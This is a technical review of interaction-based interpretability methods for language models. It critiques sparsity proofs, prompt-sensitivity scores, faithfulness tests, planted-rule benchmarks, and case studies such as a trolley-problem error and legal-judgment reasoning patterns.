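Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that AND patterns are sparse under three conditions. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over all masked prompts that keep $m$ words.

1. No pattern contains more than $M$ words.
2. The average $\bar u(m)$ never falls as $m$ grows.
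3. For every $m' \le m$, $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ for some positive constant $p$.

If $p$ is 1, for example, the third condition means that prompts with half the words keep at least half of the effect on average. Under these conditions, the number of patterns of order $k$ with a size of at least $\tau$ grows no faster than

$$\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta_k|},$$

where $\delta$ is a correction that the proof also bounds. The number $\eta_k$ is the sum of all order-$k$ coefficients divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is close to zero when positive and negative patterns cancel, and the bound is then very weak.

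Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each as the units. They counted a pattern as salient if it was at least 5 percent as large as the largest one.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Salient patterns, average | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Upper bound from the proof, average | 198 | 293 | 184 |

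The observed counts are low, given that 1,024 patterns are possible. The proof accounts for only part of this, since its bound is four to seven times higher than those counts. The researchers set $M$ to 9, which excludes only the pattern of all ten words. Sentences that failed the second condition were also fairly sparse, averaging 43 to 80 patterns.

Negation can violate the second condition. In the "not bad" example, the average output is 0 with neither word, −2 with one word, and +1 with both. The proof therefore does not cover one of the clearest cases of words working together.

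A newer version of the theory replaces the first and third conditions with a limit on how sharply $\bar u(m)$ can bend. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested it on language models with up to 14 billion parameters and on image and 3D-shape classifiers. For each language prompt, the researchers chose ten words or phrases by hand. The average number of salient patterns ranged from 10 to 79 out of about 2,000, with no clear trend by model size. The 100 largest patterns reproduced the outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997.

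SPEX, by contrast, explained only about half to two thirds of the variation in Llama's outputs on most question-answering passages. The two results are compatible because SPEX was tested on predicting outputs for new masks of passages with dozens of sentences, while Zhang and colleagues fitted 100 patterns to 1,024 outputs and measured the fit on those same outputs. Their result shows that a few chosen phrases combine in a simple way while the rest of the prompt stays fixed.

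Comparing models gives better evidence that the patterns reflect something real. When two language models predicted the same next token for a prompt, they shared many of their one- and two-word patterns, including the signs. Random numbers would not produce that agreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR patterns are not the only possible way to represent what a network does.

### Fifty models and five templates

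Qin and colleagues used the patterns to study prompt sensitivity, the tendency of models to respond differently after a trivial change in wording or formatting. They tested 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families on multiple-choice questions from ARC, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects.

Each question appeared in five templates that differed only in formatting, such as "A)" instead of "A.", two colons instead of one, or capital letters. The template stays unmasked, so the question about which animal does not lay eggs has 13 units to mask (nine words and four one-word options). Each template therefore requires $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ masked runs. All five templates take 40,960 runs per model, or about two million for the 50 models.

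With the largest pattern for each prompt scaled to 1, the researchers kept those above 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. If a pattern has an effect of $a$ under one template and $b$ under the other, its instability is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\bigl(|a|+|b|\bigr)/2}.$$

The interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) is the average of this quantity over patterns, template pairs and questions. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2. In the question about eggs, the pattern of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed and scores 0.03, while the pattern of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed sign and scores 2. Every sign reversal scores 2, even a small one from 0.11 to −0.01.

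On ARC, scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3. These scores are high. Of the 50 models, 38 score above 1.5, which is what two unrelated sets of numbers would average if their sizes followed an exponential distribution. Half the pairs would have opposite signs and score 2, and the rest would average 1. The 0.1 threshold would raise this chance level, because every pair that counts has at least one large effect. The exact level depends on the real distribution of sizes, and randomly re-pairing the patterns from the two templates could provide an estimate of it.

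When changing the template changed the model's answer, about 50 percent of the salient patterns reversed sign, the rate expected by chance. Only 2.7 to 6.8 percent kept their sign and stayed between half and double their original size. Most patterns were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

IPS does track something that matters to users. Models with lower scores also gave the same answer more consistently across templates.

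### Tuning, scale, architecture and examples

Instruction-tuned models had more stable interaction patterns than their base versions in 14 of 15 pairs, with an average difference of 0.09. The table shows six of the pairs.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1.578 | 1.368 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.555 | 1.425 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.752 | 1.631 |
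| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| OLMoE-7B | 1.711 | 1.723 |

I find this the most convincing result in the study because the direction is so consistent. The largest difference, in Qwen2-7B, is the least trustworthy because the two versions received different placeholders for masked words. The base version received a dedicated padding token, while the tuned version received the end-of-text token. The other pairs used the same placeholder for both versions.

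Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning, which they suggest teaches models what a template is for. The comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, since many released chat models have also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. A base model may also be less sure that it should answer with a letter. Baniecki and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their base and tuned Gemma 3 models gave different results.

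Larger models were generally more stable. In the tuned Qwen2.5 series, the score fell with each increase in size, from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion. In the OLMo-2 series, it fell from 1.739 at 1 billion to 1.629 at 7 billion, then stayed about the same up to 32 billion. The tuned Qwen3-8B was slightly less stable than the 4-billion-parameter version, but the two models had different placeholders.

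Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, were less stable than ordinary "dense" models. Qin and colleagues compared four pairs of models that use similar numbers of parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model was less stable in all four, scoring 0.06 to 0.10 higher on ARC and also higher on MMLU. They suggest that a change in formatting may send the same words to different experts. This is plausible, but some of the pairs come from different model generations, and the study did not track the routing.

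Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered the scores, and for most models the first example made the biggest difference. Part of that drop may come from an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter, which appears at the start of the prompts with examples but not in the original templates. Testing a prompt with the instruction but no examples would separate the two effects.

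Qin and colleagues tested whether the findings extend beyond multiple-choice questions by running mainly Llama-2 models on Dolly-15k, a collection of open-ended instructions. One prompt asks which characters in a list from *The X-Files* are bald or balding, and the researchers reduced it to 13 words and phrases. The same four factors lowered the scores, both when the researchers changed the template and when they paraphrased or reordered the instructions. Paraphrases make the comparison less exact, because someone must first decide that "losing their hair or bald" corresponds to "bald or balding" before comparing the phrases' patterns.

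### Are larger patterns less stable?

Qin and colleagues also divided the patterns into three groups by order, the number of words in a pattern. For a 13-word question, patterns in the three groups have up to four words, five to eight, and nine or more. Patterns with more words were less stable. Tuning, scale, dense architecture and examples mostly stabilized the smallest patterns and had little effect on the largest, a result the researchers call unexpected. They conclude that models represent complex patterns unstably.

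Simple arithmetic could produce both findings. If a new template shifts every output by an independent random amount, the shifts add up in the same way as random errors, so an AND coefficient of order $k$ changes by about $2^{k/2}\sigma$:

| Words in the pattern | Outputs combined | Typical change if $\sigma = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4.5 |

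In this example every output is equally stable, but an eight-word pattern changes 11 times as much as a single-word pattern. Ren and colleagues point out the same problem, noting that random noise in the outputs can make sparse patterns look dense.

Amplified noise would also explain why the four factors barely affect large patterns. If tuning halves $\sigma$, single-word effects become clearly more stable, but the typical change in a 13-word pattern only falls from 4.5 to about 2.3. That is probably still larger than any real interaction among 13 words, so the pattern's sign would stay close to random and its IPS would barely change.

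Splitting the outputs into AND and OR parts weakens the amplification but may sharpen the contrast between small and large patterns. An error in one output spreads to every AND pattern that contains all the words kept in that prompt, or to every OR pattern that contains all the masked words. An error in a nearly complete prompt therefore affects fewer patterns if it is assigned to the AND part, and an error in a nearly empty prompt affects fewer if it is assigned to the OR part. Suppose the extraction assigns errors to the AND part when at least seven of 13 words remain, and to the OR part otherwise. Patterns of six words or fewer then contain no error, while the error is $3\sigma$ in patterns of eight words and $64\sigma$ in patterns of 13. If each error were split evenly between the two parts, the errors would add almost three times as much to the total that the procedure minimizes, so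 the procedure should arrive at something close to this arrangement. Small patterns would then look stable partly because the procedure moves the noise into larger ones.

The share of the measured instability that this explains depends on how independent the shifts are. A shift that is the same for every masked prompt cancels out of all the coefficients, while one that occurs only when "NOT" is present changes only the coefficient for "NOT". Prompts that differ by one word probably respond to a new template in similar ways, which would reduce the amplification.

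Rounding errors alone are too small to account for the results. Qin and colleagues ran the models with 16-bit numbers, which represent a logit between 16 and 32 in steps of 1/64. Rounding the final logit gives a typical error of 0.0045, which grows to 0.07 for an eight-word AND pattern and 0.4 for a 13-word one. Rounding inside the network adds to this, but most of the instability in smaller patterns must come from real changes in the outputs. Even small changes could have this effect. For example, the pattern of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed by 0.58, and independent shifts of about 0.14 in its 16 outputs would be enough to produce that change.

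The study's robustness checks mostly don't address amplified noise. Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, but a threshold removes small coefficients, and amplified noise can be large. If the instability came only from small fluctuations around a few solid patterns, a stricter threshold should lower the scores, yet 27 of the 50 models scored higher at 0.20 than at 0.05. Repeating the analysis on MMLU and Dolly-15k doesn't rule out amplified noise either, since the same formula amplifies errors on those datasets.

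Li and Zhang's allowance for small errors in each output addresses the problem more directly, but the extraction formula that Qin and colleagues give does not include it. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which compares models using similar word-level patterns, also notes that sparse patterns do not capture small fluctuations in the outputs well.

A better check could use the existing runs. For each question, one could take the output shifts between two templates, randomly reassign them among the masked prompts, and extract the patterns again. If the real high-order patterns were no less stable than the shuffled ones, there would be no reason to say that models handle complex combinations of words unreliably. The advantage of tuned models over base models would still hold, because noise amplification affects both versions in the same way, so a lower score for the tuned version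 still means that its outputs shift less relative to the effects of the words.

### Patterns during fine-tuning

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* fine-tuned several models on emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions, and extracted interaction patterns at successive training steps. The models were already instruction-tuned, so the study shows the effect of further training on a narrower task rather than the change from a base model to a tuned one.

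Most of the patterns that disappeared were gone within about the first 1,000 steps. They were mainly high-order, their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out, and almost none of them appeared in a second language model. The patterns that survived involved fewer words, and in most cases more than half of them also appeared in the second model. Later in training, many new high-order patterns emerged while the gap between training and test loss widened. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning first removes noise and then overfits, and they suggest using the patterns to decide when to stop training.

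Measurement error would resemble the patterns labelled noise in many ways. It would be positive as often as negative, differ between models and appear mainly in larger sets. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that, in image classifiers and a small BERT model, patterns that fail to generalize are most common at medium orders. They note that random noise produces the same distribution. With ten words and independent errors in the outputs, false AND patterns have the greatest total strength at order six, because there are many six-word sets and each combines 64 outputs.

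The researchers' counting method may also exaggerate the later stage. A pattern counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every step they check. If it drops below once and returns, it counts as newly emerged from then on. Patterns that fluctuate around the threshold would therefore inflate the count of new patterns as training continues, even if the model learned nothing new. The widening loss gap is independent evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show that these patterns caused it. One could estimate how many patterns are wrongly counted as new by extracting patterns from a single checkpoint under two of Qin and colleagues' templates and counting how many seem to emerge between them.

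## Testing whether a measured interaction is correct

Running the model on every masked version of a short prompt gives exact interactions, but these may describe only how the model handles masked text. No one knows which interactions a large language model uses when it processes the original prompt, so researchers test interaction scores indirectly. They check whether the scores predict the model's outputs, match human judgements or recover a planted rule.

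### Predicting the output for masked prompts

The usual test is whether a formula $\hat v$ built from the interactions predicts outputs that the researchers did not use to fit it. Butler and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{S}\bigl(\hat v(S) - v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{S}\bigl(v(S) - \bar v\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average output over all masked prompts. A perfect formula has an $R^2$ of 1. A formula that always predicts the average has an $R^2$ of 0, and a worse one has a negative $R^2$. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, can fall below zero. Shapley values divide up the effect of the whole prompt, which doesn't make them good predictors for partly masked ones. For long prompts, the researchers estimate $R^2$ from 1,000 new random masks.

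A high $R^2$ limits the errors in the Fourier coefficients, because the squares of these errors add up to the mean squared prediction error. If the outputs have a variance of 4 and $R^2$ is 0.9, the squared errors total 0.4, so no coefficient can be off by more than 0.63. But a pair's Banzhaf interaction is four times its Fourier coefficient, so it could still be off by 2.5.

The choice of masks is a bigger problem. Uniform random masking keeps each word with probability one half. In a 100-word prompt, 99.8 percent of these masks remove between 35 and 65 words, and fewer than one in $10^{22}$ remove five or fewer. A formula can therefore have a high $R^2$ and still mispredict the effect of edits a person would make, such as deleting one adjective.

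*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents FIxLIP, a method that lets the researcher choose the probability $p$ of keeping each token. They tested it on models that measure how well a caption matches an image. Explanations fitted with $p = 0.7$ worked better when up to half of the input was missing, and those fitted with $p = 0.3$ worked better when more than half was missing.

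Even when each word is kept with probability $p = 0.7$, a 100-word prompt loses about 30 words. To test small edits, one could run all 5,050 versions of the prompt with one or two words missing, which is about as many runs as ProxySPEX uses for a prompt of that length. A formula without interactions may already predict most of these outputs, so one should measure how much the interactions improve the prediction.

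*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful only if it predicts the effects of masking and the model was trained on such masked inputs. For an ordinary language model, a high $R^2$ meets only the first condition.

### Removing and restoring words

Removal tests use the scores to choose which words to remove or keep, then measure how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the highest-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Deletion and insertion curves show the output as words are removed or added back one at a time.

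With interactions, a ranked list of words is no longer enough. Suppose "excellent" adds 2 to a review's score, while "never" and "fails" each subtract 1 alone but add 3 together. The Shapley values are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. For each number of words, the FIxLIP test finds the set with the highest predicted output and the set with the lowest, then runs the model on both:

| Set to find | Chosen with pair scores | Actual $v$ | Chosen with Shapley values | Actual $v$ |
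|---|---|---|---|---|
| best single word | excellent | 2 | excellent | 2 |
| worst single word | never | −1 | never | −1 |
| best two words | never, fails | 3 | excellent, never | 1 |
| worst two words | excellent, never | 1 | never, fails | 3 |

The test adds up the differences between the best and worst sets, which gives $3 + 2 = 5$ for the pair scores and $3 - 2 = 1$ for the Shapley values. The best pair does not contain the best single word, so no ranking of single words could produce both.

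On 1,000 captioned images, FIxLIP did better on the removal test than the single-token methods and xCLIP, an earlier interaction method. But xCLIP was better at linking four object names to the right parts of an image, scoring 0.92 against at most 0.86 for FIxLIP, so a method can find the right links and still predict the effects of removal badly. Baniecki and colleagues think xCLIP fails the removal test because it scores only pairs of a word and an image region, leaving out the effects of single inputs and of pairs within the text or the image.

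Two words such as "dull" and "overlong" can also pass a removal test without interacting, because the test measures importance and each word can be important on its own. Checking for an interaction requires removing each word separately as well as removing both together.

The amount of text removed must be the same for every method. Ten separate pairs contain 20 words, so removing them will usually change the output more than removing ten single words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar bias in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keep 80 percent of the tokens on average, while their squares keep only 65 percent, although the ranking is the same. To correct for this, they raise each method's scores to a power chosen so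 that all methods have the same average score. After this correction, no method was consistently best at keeping sufficient information in instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models.

The choice of denominator can also distort a comparison. Butler and colleagues divide the change in output by the original output. On a logit scale, a fall from 0.1 to −0.4 then counts as a 500 percent change, while a fall from 5 to 2.5 counts as 50 percent. An average over prompts can therefore depend heavily on the few whose original output is near zero.

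### Human labels

Annotators mark the words that matter to a reader, and a model may use different ones. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) directly compares human labels with removal tests. The study used decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer without generating text.

For one small model, leave-one-out matched human judgments slightly better than Shapley values did. On emergency-room notes, 55 percent of leave-one-out's top words came from the sentences describing the important symptoms, compared with 48 percent for Shapley values. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 59 percent of its top words matched human highlights, compared with 57 percent. But Shapley values did clearly better on the removal tests, so choosing the method that best matched human judgments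 would have selected the less faithful one.

A correct measurement can also disagree with human annotations. "If the doctor left, the lawyer stayed" does not imply "The doctor left", and a reader would mark "if" as essential. The two smallest models in Delaunay's study got only 16 to 21 percent of such questions right. If a model ignores "if", a correct method should find almost no interaction between "if" and "left". An annotator would count that as a miss, although it would reveal that the model takes a shortcut by ignoring the word. The same problem affects the comparison of SPEX with marked sentences in HotpotQA and the recall scores for Gemma 3.

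Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also object that the human annotations in the HotpotQA test were a "flat set of words", while SPEX finds sets whose members depend on each other. Kang and colleagues' test used whole sentences as units, but the objection still applies. An annotator would mark sentences A, B and C whether a question required all three together or only A and either B or C.

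Researchers could avoid this by asking people whether they could answer the question from each of the eight subsets of sentences A, B and C. Each subset scores 1 if they could and 0 if they could not. If the answer requires all three sentences, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the full set. If it requires A and either B or C, the coefficients are 1 for AB, 1 for AC and −1 for all three. Researchers could then compare these human interactions with the model's.

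The objection is part of Sanchez and Yu's proposal to grade interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence. Their comparison includes iterative random forests (iRF), a method biologists use to find interactions between genes.

| Tier | Evidence required | SPEX | iRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an accurate model, an explanation that matches it, and a use for the result | Partial | Robust |
| 2 | review against independent expert knowledge | Partial | Partial |
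| 3 | stable results that different readers understand in the same way | Unaddressed | Robust |
| 4 | tests on many datasets and on cases with known answers | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | new predictions confirmed by later experiments | Unaddressed | Robust |

The assessments are brief. Yu co-authored all four graded methods, so the low grades for SPEX are easier to believe than the high grades for iRF.

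The review procedure for iRF is worth copying. In a study of heart disease, biologists judged the top-ranked interactions mixed with middle-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five effects that the method had suggested. But those experiments show that an interaction exists in heart cells, whereas a token interaction is a claim about the language model. If the model makes mistakes, a faithful account of it should include them.

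### Planting a known interaction

Researchers can create a ground truth by training a model on a rule they chose. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) generated strings from the grammars of artificial languages, made incorrect versions with minimal changes, and trained small networks to tell the two apart. They used only networks that reached 100 percent accuracy on the training and test strings, reasoning that a network could not reach that accuracy without learning the rule.

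One language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets. Each bracket depends on its partner, so those two should interact most strongly. The researchers ranked each bracket's interactions with all the others and rescaled the partner's rank so that 1 is the top and 0 the bottom. Random interaction scores would give an average rank of about 0.5.

| Method | Zero embedding | Other type of bracket | Sampled to fit the remaining brackets |
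|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Removing both together | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – |

The columns show what replaced the missing brackets. The choice of replacement mattered more than the choice between the two Shapley indices. Swapping bracket types works well because changing both partners leaves a valid string, while changing only one does not. If valid strings have an output of 1 and invalid ones 0, the interaction of two partners is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. For two brackets that are not partners, it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. But choosing this replacement requires knowing the rule in advance, and ordinary text has no obvious equivalent.

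A perfect ranking score doesn't prove that a method isolates interactions. Removing both brackets together (third row) also scored 1.000, even though it measures their joint effect without subtracting their separate effects.

A low score can also come from the model rather than a failure of the method. The network had learned the rule for real brackets but had never been trained on zero embeddings, so it may have behaved differently when it received them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates these two sources of error by running each synthetic test twice. The first run uses the true function as the model, so any error comes from the explanation method. The second run uses a model fitted to data from that function, and any additional error may come from the model.

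Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. Zero embeddings, which had worked poorly for brackets, gave some of the best results, with a score of 0.746 for Shapley interactions. They call this difficulty in transferring results from small tests to large models the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

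Later work brings planted tests closer to current models. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs datasets with models whose mechanisms are known, including interactions and effects that cancel, to serve as unit tests. Delaunay planted rules in the questions given to current decision models, such as classifying a routine clinical note as urgent if it contained a code word like "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required either of two words, others required both, and some notes contained only a near miss.

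Pairwise Shapley interactions recovered the either-word rules more reliably in log-odds than in probabilities when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but log-odds were worse for recovering the both-words rules. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the probability of "urgent" is 0.001 with neither code word, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.99 with both. The interaction is 0.59 in probability, more than half of the total effect. In log-odds it is only 0.46 out of a total effect of 11.5, because the rise from 0.001 to 0.2 is very large on that scale.

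A rule in a prompt can serve as ground truth only if the model follows it. This is easy to check for a rule with two code words by running all four combinations of the words being present or absent before calculating any scores.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that a faithfulness score near zero can mean either that the method is wrong or that the test could not have detected a correct method. The study therefore includes pairs of sentences that differ by one sentiment word, where the direction of the change is known. An interaction test could include a similar check with "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad".

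### Syntax and idioms

Singhvi and colleagues compared measured interactions with linguistic structure in a 2024 study of GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens. Besides idioms, they examined syntactic distance, the number of grammatical links between two words in a sentence's parse tree. They correlated this distance with interaction strength, again comparing only pairs of words equally far apart in the text.

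Every statistically significant correlation was negative, meaning that grammatically closer words interacted more strongly. By chance, about half would have been positive. The relationship was stronger in BERT, especially for words far apart. GPT-2 had much stronger interactions between nearby words. The researchers concluded that BERT's interactions depend more on syntax.

That conclusion needs more support, because they removed words only by replacing them with padding. In Jumelet and Zuidema's tests on RoBERTa, changing the replacement from padding to sampled words lowered the agreement with syntax from 0.757 to 0.491 when both words were removed together. BERT and GPT-2 may simply respond differently to padding.

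The findings on idioms also changed between versions. The abstract of the 2023 workshop paper, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, reported stronger interactions within idioms in next-token models and "to a lesser degree" in masked ones. In the 2024 version, BERT, a masked model, showed the more consistent effect.

Later studies use more specific linguistic tests. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides labelled sentences for subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines which noun controls the verb, but uses them to evaluate single-token scores rather than interactions. Baniecki and colleagues included word connotations and negations among the labelled interactions in their Gemma 3 prompts. Neither study repeats the comparison with syntactic distance, so the contrast between GPT-2 and BERT still needs testing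 on instruction-tuned models.

### Which tests to combine

Suppose a method reports that "not" and "bad" have the strongest interaction in a 100-word prompt. Four checks together would justify trusting that score:

1. **Measure the pair directly.** Keep the other 98 words in place and calculate the difference from four outputs. Repeat this with deletion, a placeholder and a natural replacement. The sign should stay the same, and any large change in size belongs in the report of the result.
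2. **Compare it with random pairs.** Fifty other pairs require at most 151 runs for each way of removing words. This matters because the method picked the largest of 4,950 estimates. If all of them were independent random errors, the largest would still be nearly four standard errors from zero.
3. **Plant a rule.** Add a two-word rule to a prompt of similar length, confirm that the model follows it, and see whether the same method finds it. Near misses should produce no such interaction.
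4. **Predict new wording.** Write fluent variations of the prompt and record the expected changes before running them. If "not" reverses the effect of "bad", removing "not" should make the review more negative. Replacing "bad" with "terrible" should test whether the effect extends beyond one word.

A broader claim, such as "30 interactions explain the response," also needs a high $R^2$ on both lightly and heavily masked prompts and a clear improvement over single-token scores. Human labels help choose which pairs to test, but they cannot replace any of these checks.

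## What joint token effects show about reasoning

Suppose that "capital" and "Dallas" have a strong interaction in a geography question, and that the score passes every check. It is tempting to conclude that the model reasoned by combining the two words. That conclusion requires four things to be true:

1. The output depends on the combination of the two words, and not just on each one separately.
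2. It does so in the prompt as written, and not just in damaged versions of it.
3. The model reaches its answer by combining information from the two words, instead of recognizing a phrase it has stored.
4. Its way of combining them follows the logic of the question, so it would also work for other cities.

An interaction score directly measures how much the response depends on the combination of words. Replacing those words with natural alternatives, while keeping the rest of the prompt in place, can show that this dependence does not come from damaged text. But no score calculated from masked outputs can show how the model combines the words or whether its method would work for other cities.

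### Two routes to "Austin"

Two imaginary models both complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The first looks up the state, Texas, and then its capital. The second has no record of which state Dallas is in but has memorized that "Austin" follows this phrase.

Let $v$ be the log-odds of "Austin". In both models, $v$ is 6 for the full prompt, 1 if either "capital" or "Dallas" is masked, and 0 if both are, so the interaction is $6 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 4$. The prompt has only eight words, so the second model can match the first on all 256 masked versions by storing a table of outputs. Möbius coefficients, Fourier coefficients and all the interaction indices depend only on those outputs, so they are identical for the two models. Gradient scores could differ because they also depend on how each model behaves between the masked and unmasked embeddings, but two memorizing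 models could differ from each other in the same way.

The score shows that the output depends on the combination of "capital" and "Dallas", by 4 units of log-odds, with this mask and the other six words in place, which rules out some explanations. Interaction scores are generally better at refuting explanations of a model's reasoning than at confirming them. For example, if $v$ were 6 whenever "Dallas" was present, with or without "capital", the model would not be using the request for a capital, and a two-step account of its answer would be wrong.

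New prompts can distinguish the two models. The first should also answer correctly for Lubbock or any other city it can link to Texas, while the second needs a stored phrase for each city. A large enough table of stored phrases could answer any fixed list of questions correctly, but memorization becomes a less plausible explanation as the questions become more varied. The other option is to look inside the model for a representation of Texas and change it.

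### The trolley that rolls away

Kang and colleagues used SPEX, their search method for long prompts, to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people tied to the track. A lever can switch the trolley's direction, but pulling it might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. They asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The correct answer is "True", but the model answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time.

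The researchers masked words in the story with an unknown-word token and scored each result as the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". If the model answers only "True" or "False", its error rate corresponds to a score of about −2.5. Single-token Shapley values were most negative for the two occurrences of "trolley", while the sentence about stretching seemed to help. Using SPEX, they also found a negative four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

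These four words jointly affect the score. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the model "may be over-fit" to the original puzzle. That is reasonable, since the words are typical of the original and the group does not include "away", the word that changes the answer.

However, the sign is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reported score is one of SPEX's Fourier coefficients, the term lowers the score when all four words are present, raises it when one is masked, and lowers it again when two are masked. A memory triggered by the four words together should behave more like an AND, affecting the score only when all four are present. Testing all 16 combinations of masked and unmasked words, with the rest of the story left in place, would show which pattern the model follows.

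The researchers also never masked the question, so their scores cannot show whether its "not" caused the trouble. A model that prefers to answer "False" would make the same mistake without recalling any puzzle, and so would a model that fails to keep track of direction in any story. Two edits would separate these explanations:

| Prompt | Model recalls the original puzzle | Model misses the direction in any story | Model prefers "False" |
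|---|---|---|---|
| altered puzzle | False | False | False |
| same story, asking whether "You should pull the lever" | True | True | False |
| unfamiliar objects instead of a trolley and lever | True | False | False |

The table shows the answer each explanation predicts. Several explanations may be partly right, so a test would need dozens of rewordings and the change in log-odds for each. Changing "away from" to "towards" would also help, because a score that barely changes would show that the model does not use the direction.

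This last edit could also replace masking. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calculates interactions between an input and one chosen alternative, using mixtures of the two as the intermediate cases. If the original and altered puzzles differ in three phrases, there are only eight mixtures, and a careful writer can make them all fluent.

### "Unreliable" patterns in legal judgments

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), Quanshi Zhang's group tried to measure, across many cases, how much of a model's reasoning is wrong. The group extracted AND and OR patterns from models that had to name the offence in a legal case. It tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B-Instruct and BAI-Law-13B. It drew 100 cases from each of five English and Chinese datasets, but ran each legal model only on cases in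 that model's language.

Senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then voted on whether each phrase was relevant to the judgment, irrelevant or forbidden. Phrases were usually forbidden because they described what someone else did. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. For the judgment on Andy, "bit" is relevant, "morning" is irrelevant and "with a shovel" is forbidden.

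An AND pattern counted as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers divided the effect of an OR pattern equally among its phrases and counted only the shares of the relevant phrases as reliable. They then added up the absolute sizes of all the effects and calculated what fraction of the total was reliable.

SaulLM correctly convicted Andy of assault, but its reliable share was only 41.5 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for BAI-Law. Across the datasets, the researchers concluded that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment, even when the judgment was right.

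The phrase labels alone largely determine these percentages. The next table shows the expected reliable share if effects were unrelated to the labels, for Andy's axe attack and for a second case in which he knocks Bob out with a punch. Both cases have four relevant phrases. The axe case also has two irrelevant phrases and four forbidden ones, and the punch case has six irrelevant phrases and no forbidden ones.

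| Type of pattern | Axe and shovel | Punch |
|---|---|---|
| single phrase | 40% | 40% |
| AND of two phrases | 31% | 67% |
| AND of three phrases | 17% | 83% |
| OR of any size | 40% | 40% |
| SaulLM's actual share | 41.5% | 76.9% |

SaulLM's share looks much better in the punch case, but the chance level for AND patterns is also much higher there. A fair comparison would shuffle the labels within each case and report how far the real share exceeds the shuffled one.

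The single-phrase effects are also hard to interpret as mistakes. In Andy's case, "death" had an effect of −1.04 on the score for "Assault", "with a shovel" had +0.93 and "injuring" had +0.19. An AND effect for one phrase describes a text with the other nine phrases masked. When only "death" is visible, the reader can't see what Andy did or how Charlie died, so even a careful lawyer might consider a more serious charge than assault.

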